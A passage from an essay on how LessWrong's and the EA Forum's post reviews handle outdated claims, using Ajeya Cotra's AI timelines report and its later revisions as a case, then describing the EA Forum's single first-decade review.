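Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* is an even clearer example. Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published it on LessWrong in September 2020. In it, she forecast when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. She combined this with forecasts of hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and how much companies would spend.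 Her median estimate was about 2050.

Voters from the Alignment Forum ranked the report first by a wide margin in the review of posts from 2020. It came second in a combined vote of all users, behind a project for estimating the risk of catching covid. The team published these results on 2 February 2022.

In August 2022, Cotra published an update in which her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2040, 18 years away. Two years earlier, her median had been 30 years away. She also raised the probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, since AI that could automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation.

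The voters could not have known in February that the report's author would change its forecast date by a decade six months after it won the award for standing the test of time. Most of them probably admired the report for its method anyway, and someone can consider a forecast important work without agreeing with its date. But the date is what people remember and repeat.

Cotra's update was eligible for the review of 2022 posts, which gave reviewers another chance to point this out, but it isn't among the 161 posts in that year's ranking. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, another writer's critique of the method, came 152nd. A reader who relies on the review will therefore find the old forecast much more easily than its replacement.

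Cotra discussed timelines again in November 2023, in a dialogue with the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. They estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people currently do entirely remotely. Her median was 13 years, or about 2036, compared with 4 years for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil. This isn't the same event as transformative AI, so this median can't be compared directly with her earlier ones, but it suggests that her expectations had moved further in the same direction.

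The dialogue *AI Timelines* came 9th in the review of 2023 posts. One reviewer thought it held up pretty well, but had since moved from a view slightly faster than Cotra's to one about halfway between hers and Kokotajlo's. By halfway, the reviewer meant the geometric mean, √(13 × 4), or about 7 years. For a forecast, this kind of review is more useful than a rank, because readers can see which way an informed person's view has moved since the post came out.

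LessWrong has opened every review so far between 21 November and 5 December, so the review of 2025 posts should open around the start of December 2026. DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders will be eligible, but the earlier posts that raised hopes for the method won't be, because the reviews for their years are over.

### The EA Forum's only review

The EA Forum copied the idea once and addressed the age problem by making every post from before 2021 eligible. The announcement, *Effective Altruism: The First Decade* (2021), explains that the review would assess what each post had achieved since publication. Voting began in December 2021 and ended on 1 February 2022.

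The Forum defined its negative votes in more detail than the review it was modeled on. A −1 was for a post that was "misleading, slightly harmful, or exceedingly unimportant", a −4 might go to one whose ideas had damaged the community, and a −9 to one with a worse effect on the movement's thinking than almost anything else. This gave voters a way to report harm, but the −1 category groups misleading posts, which need a warning, with unimportant ones, which can be left alone.

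The prizes were better suited to correcting outdated claims. The Forum offered up to $15,000 in total, with up to $5,000 each for the best posts, the best reviews, and authors who updated their posts during the review. It hoped that authors would revisit their work and fix errors, and that the early votes would help them see which posts were most worth updating.

The Forum also had too few reviewers. Users nominated 592 of its more than 4,000 posts, but a few days before the deadline only 61 of the nominated posts had a review. As on LessWrong, a post without a review could not reach the final vote.

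The review also led to new copies of old texts, because users could nominate an essay from another site by reposting it. One user reposted several essays by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, and then learned that he dislikes reposts because they make it harder to keep his work up to date. The user cut the copies down to a summary and a table of contents, with a warning that the contents might have changed since.

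One commenter hoped that the review would become annual. The EA Forum now describes it in the past tense, as an initiative covering the site's first decade, so posts from 2021 onwards have had no similar review.
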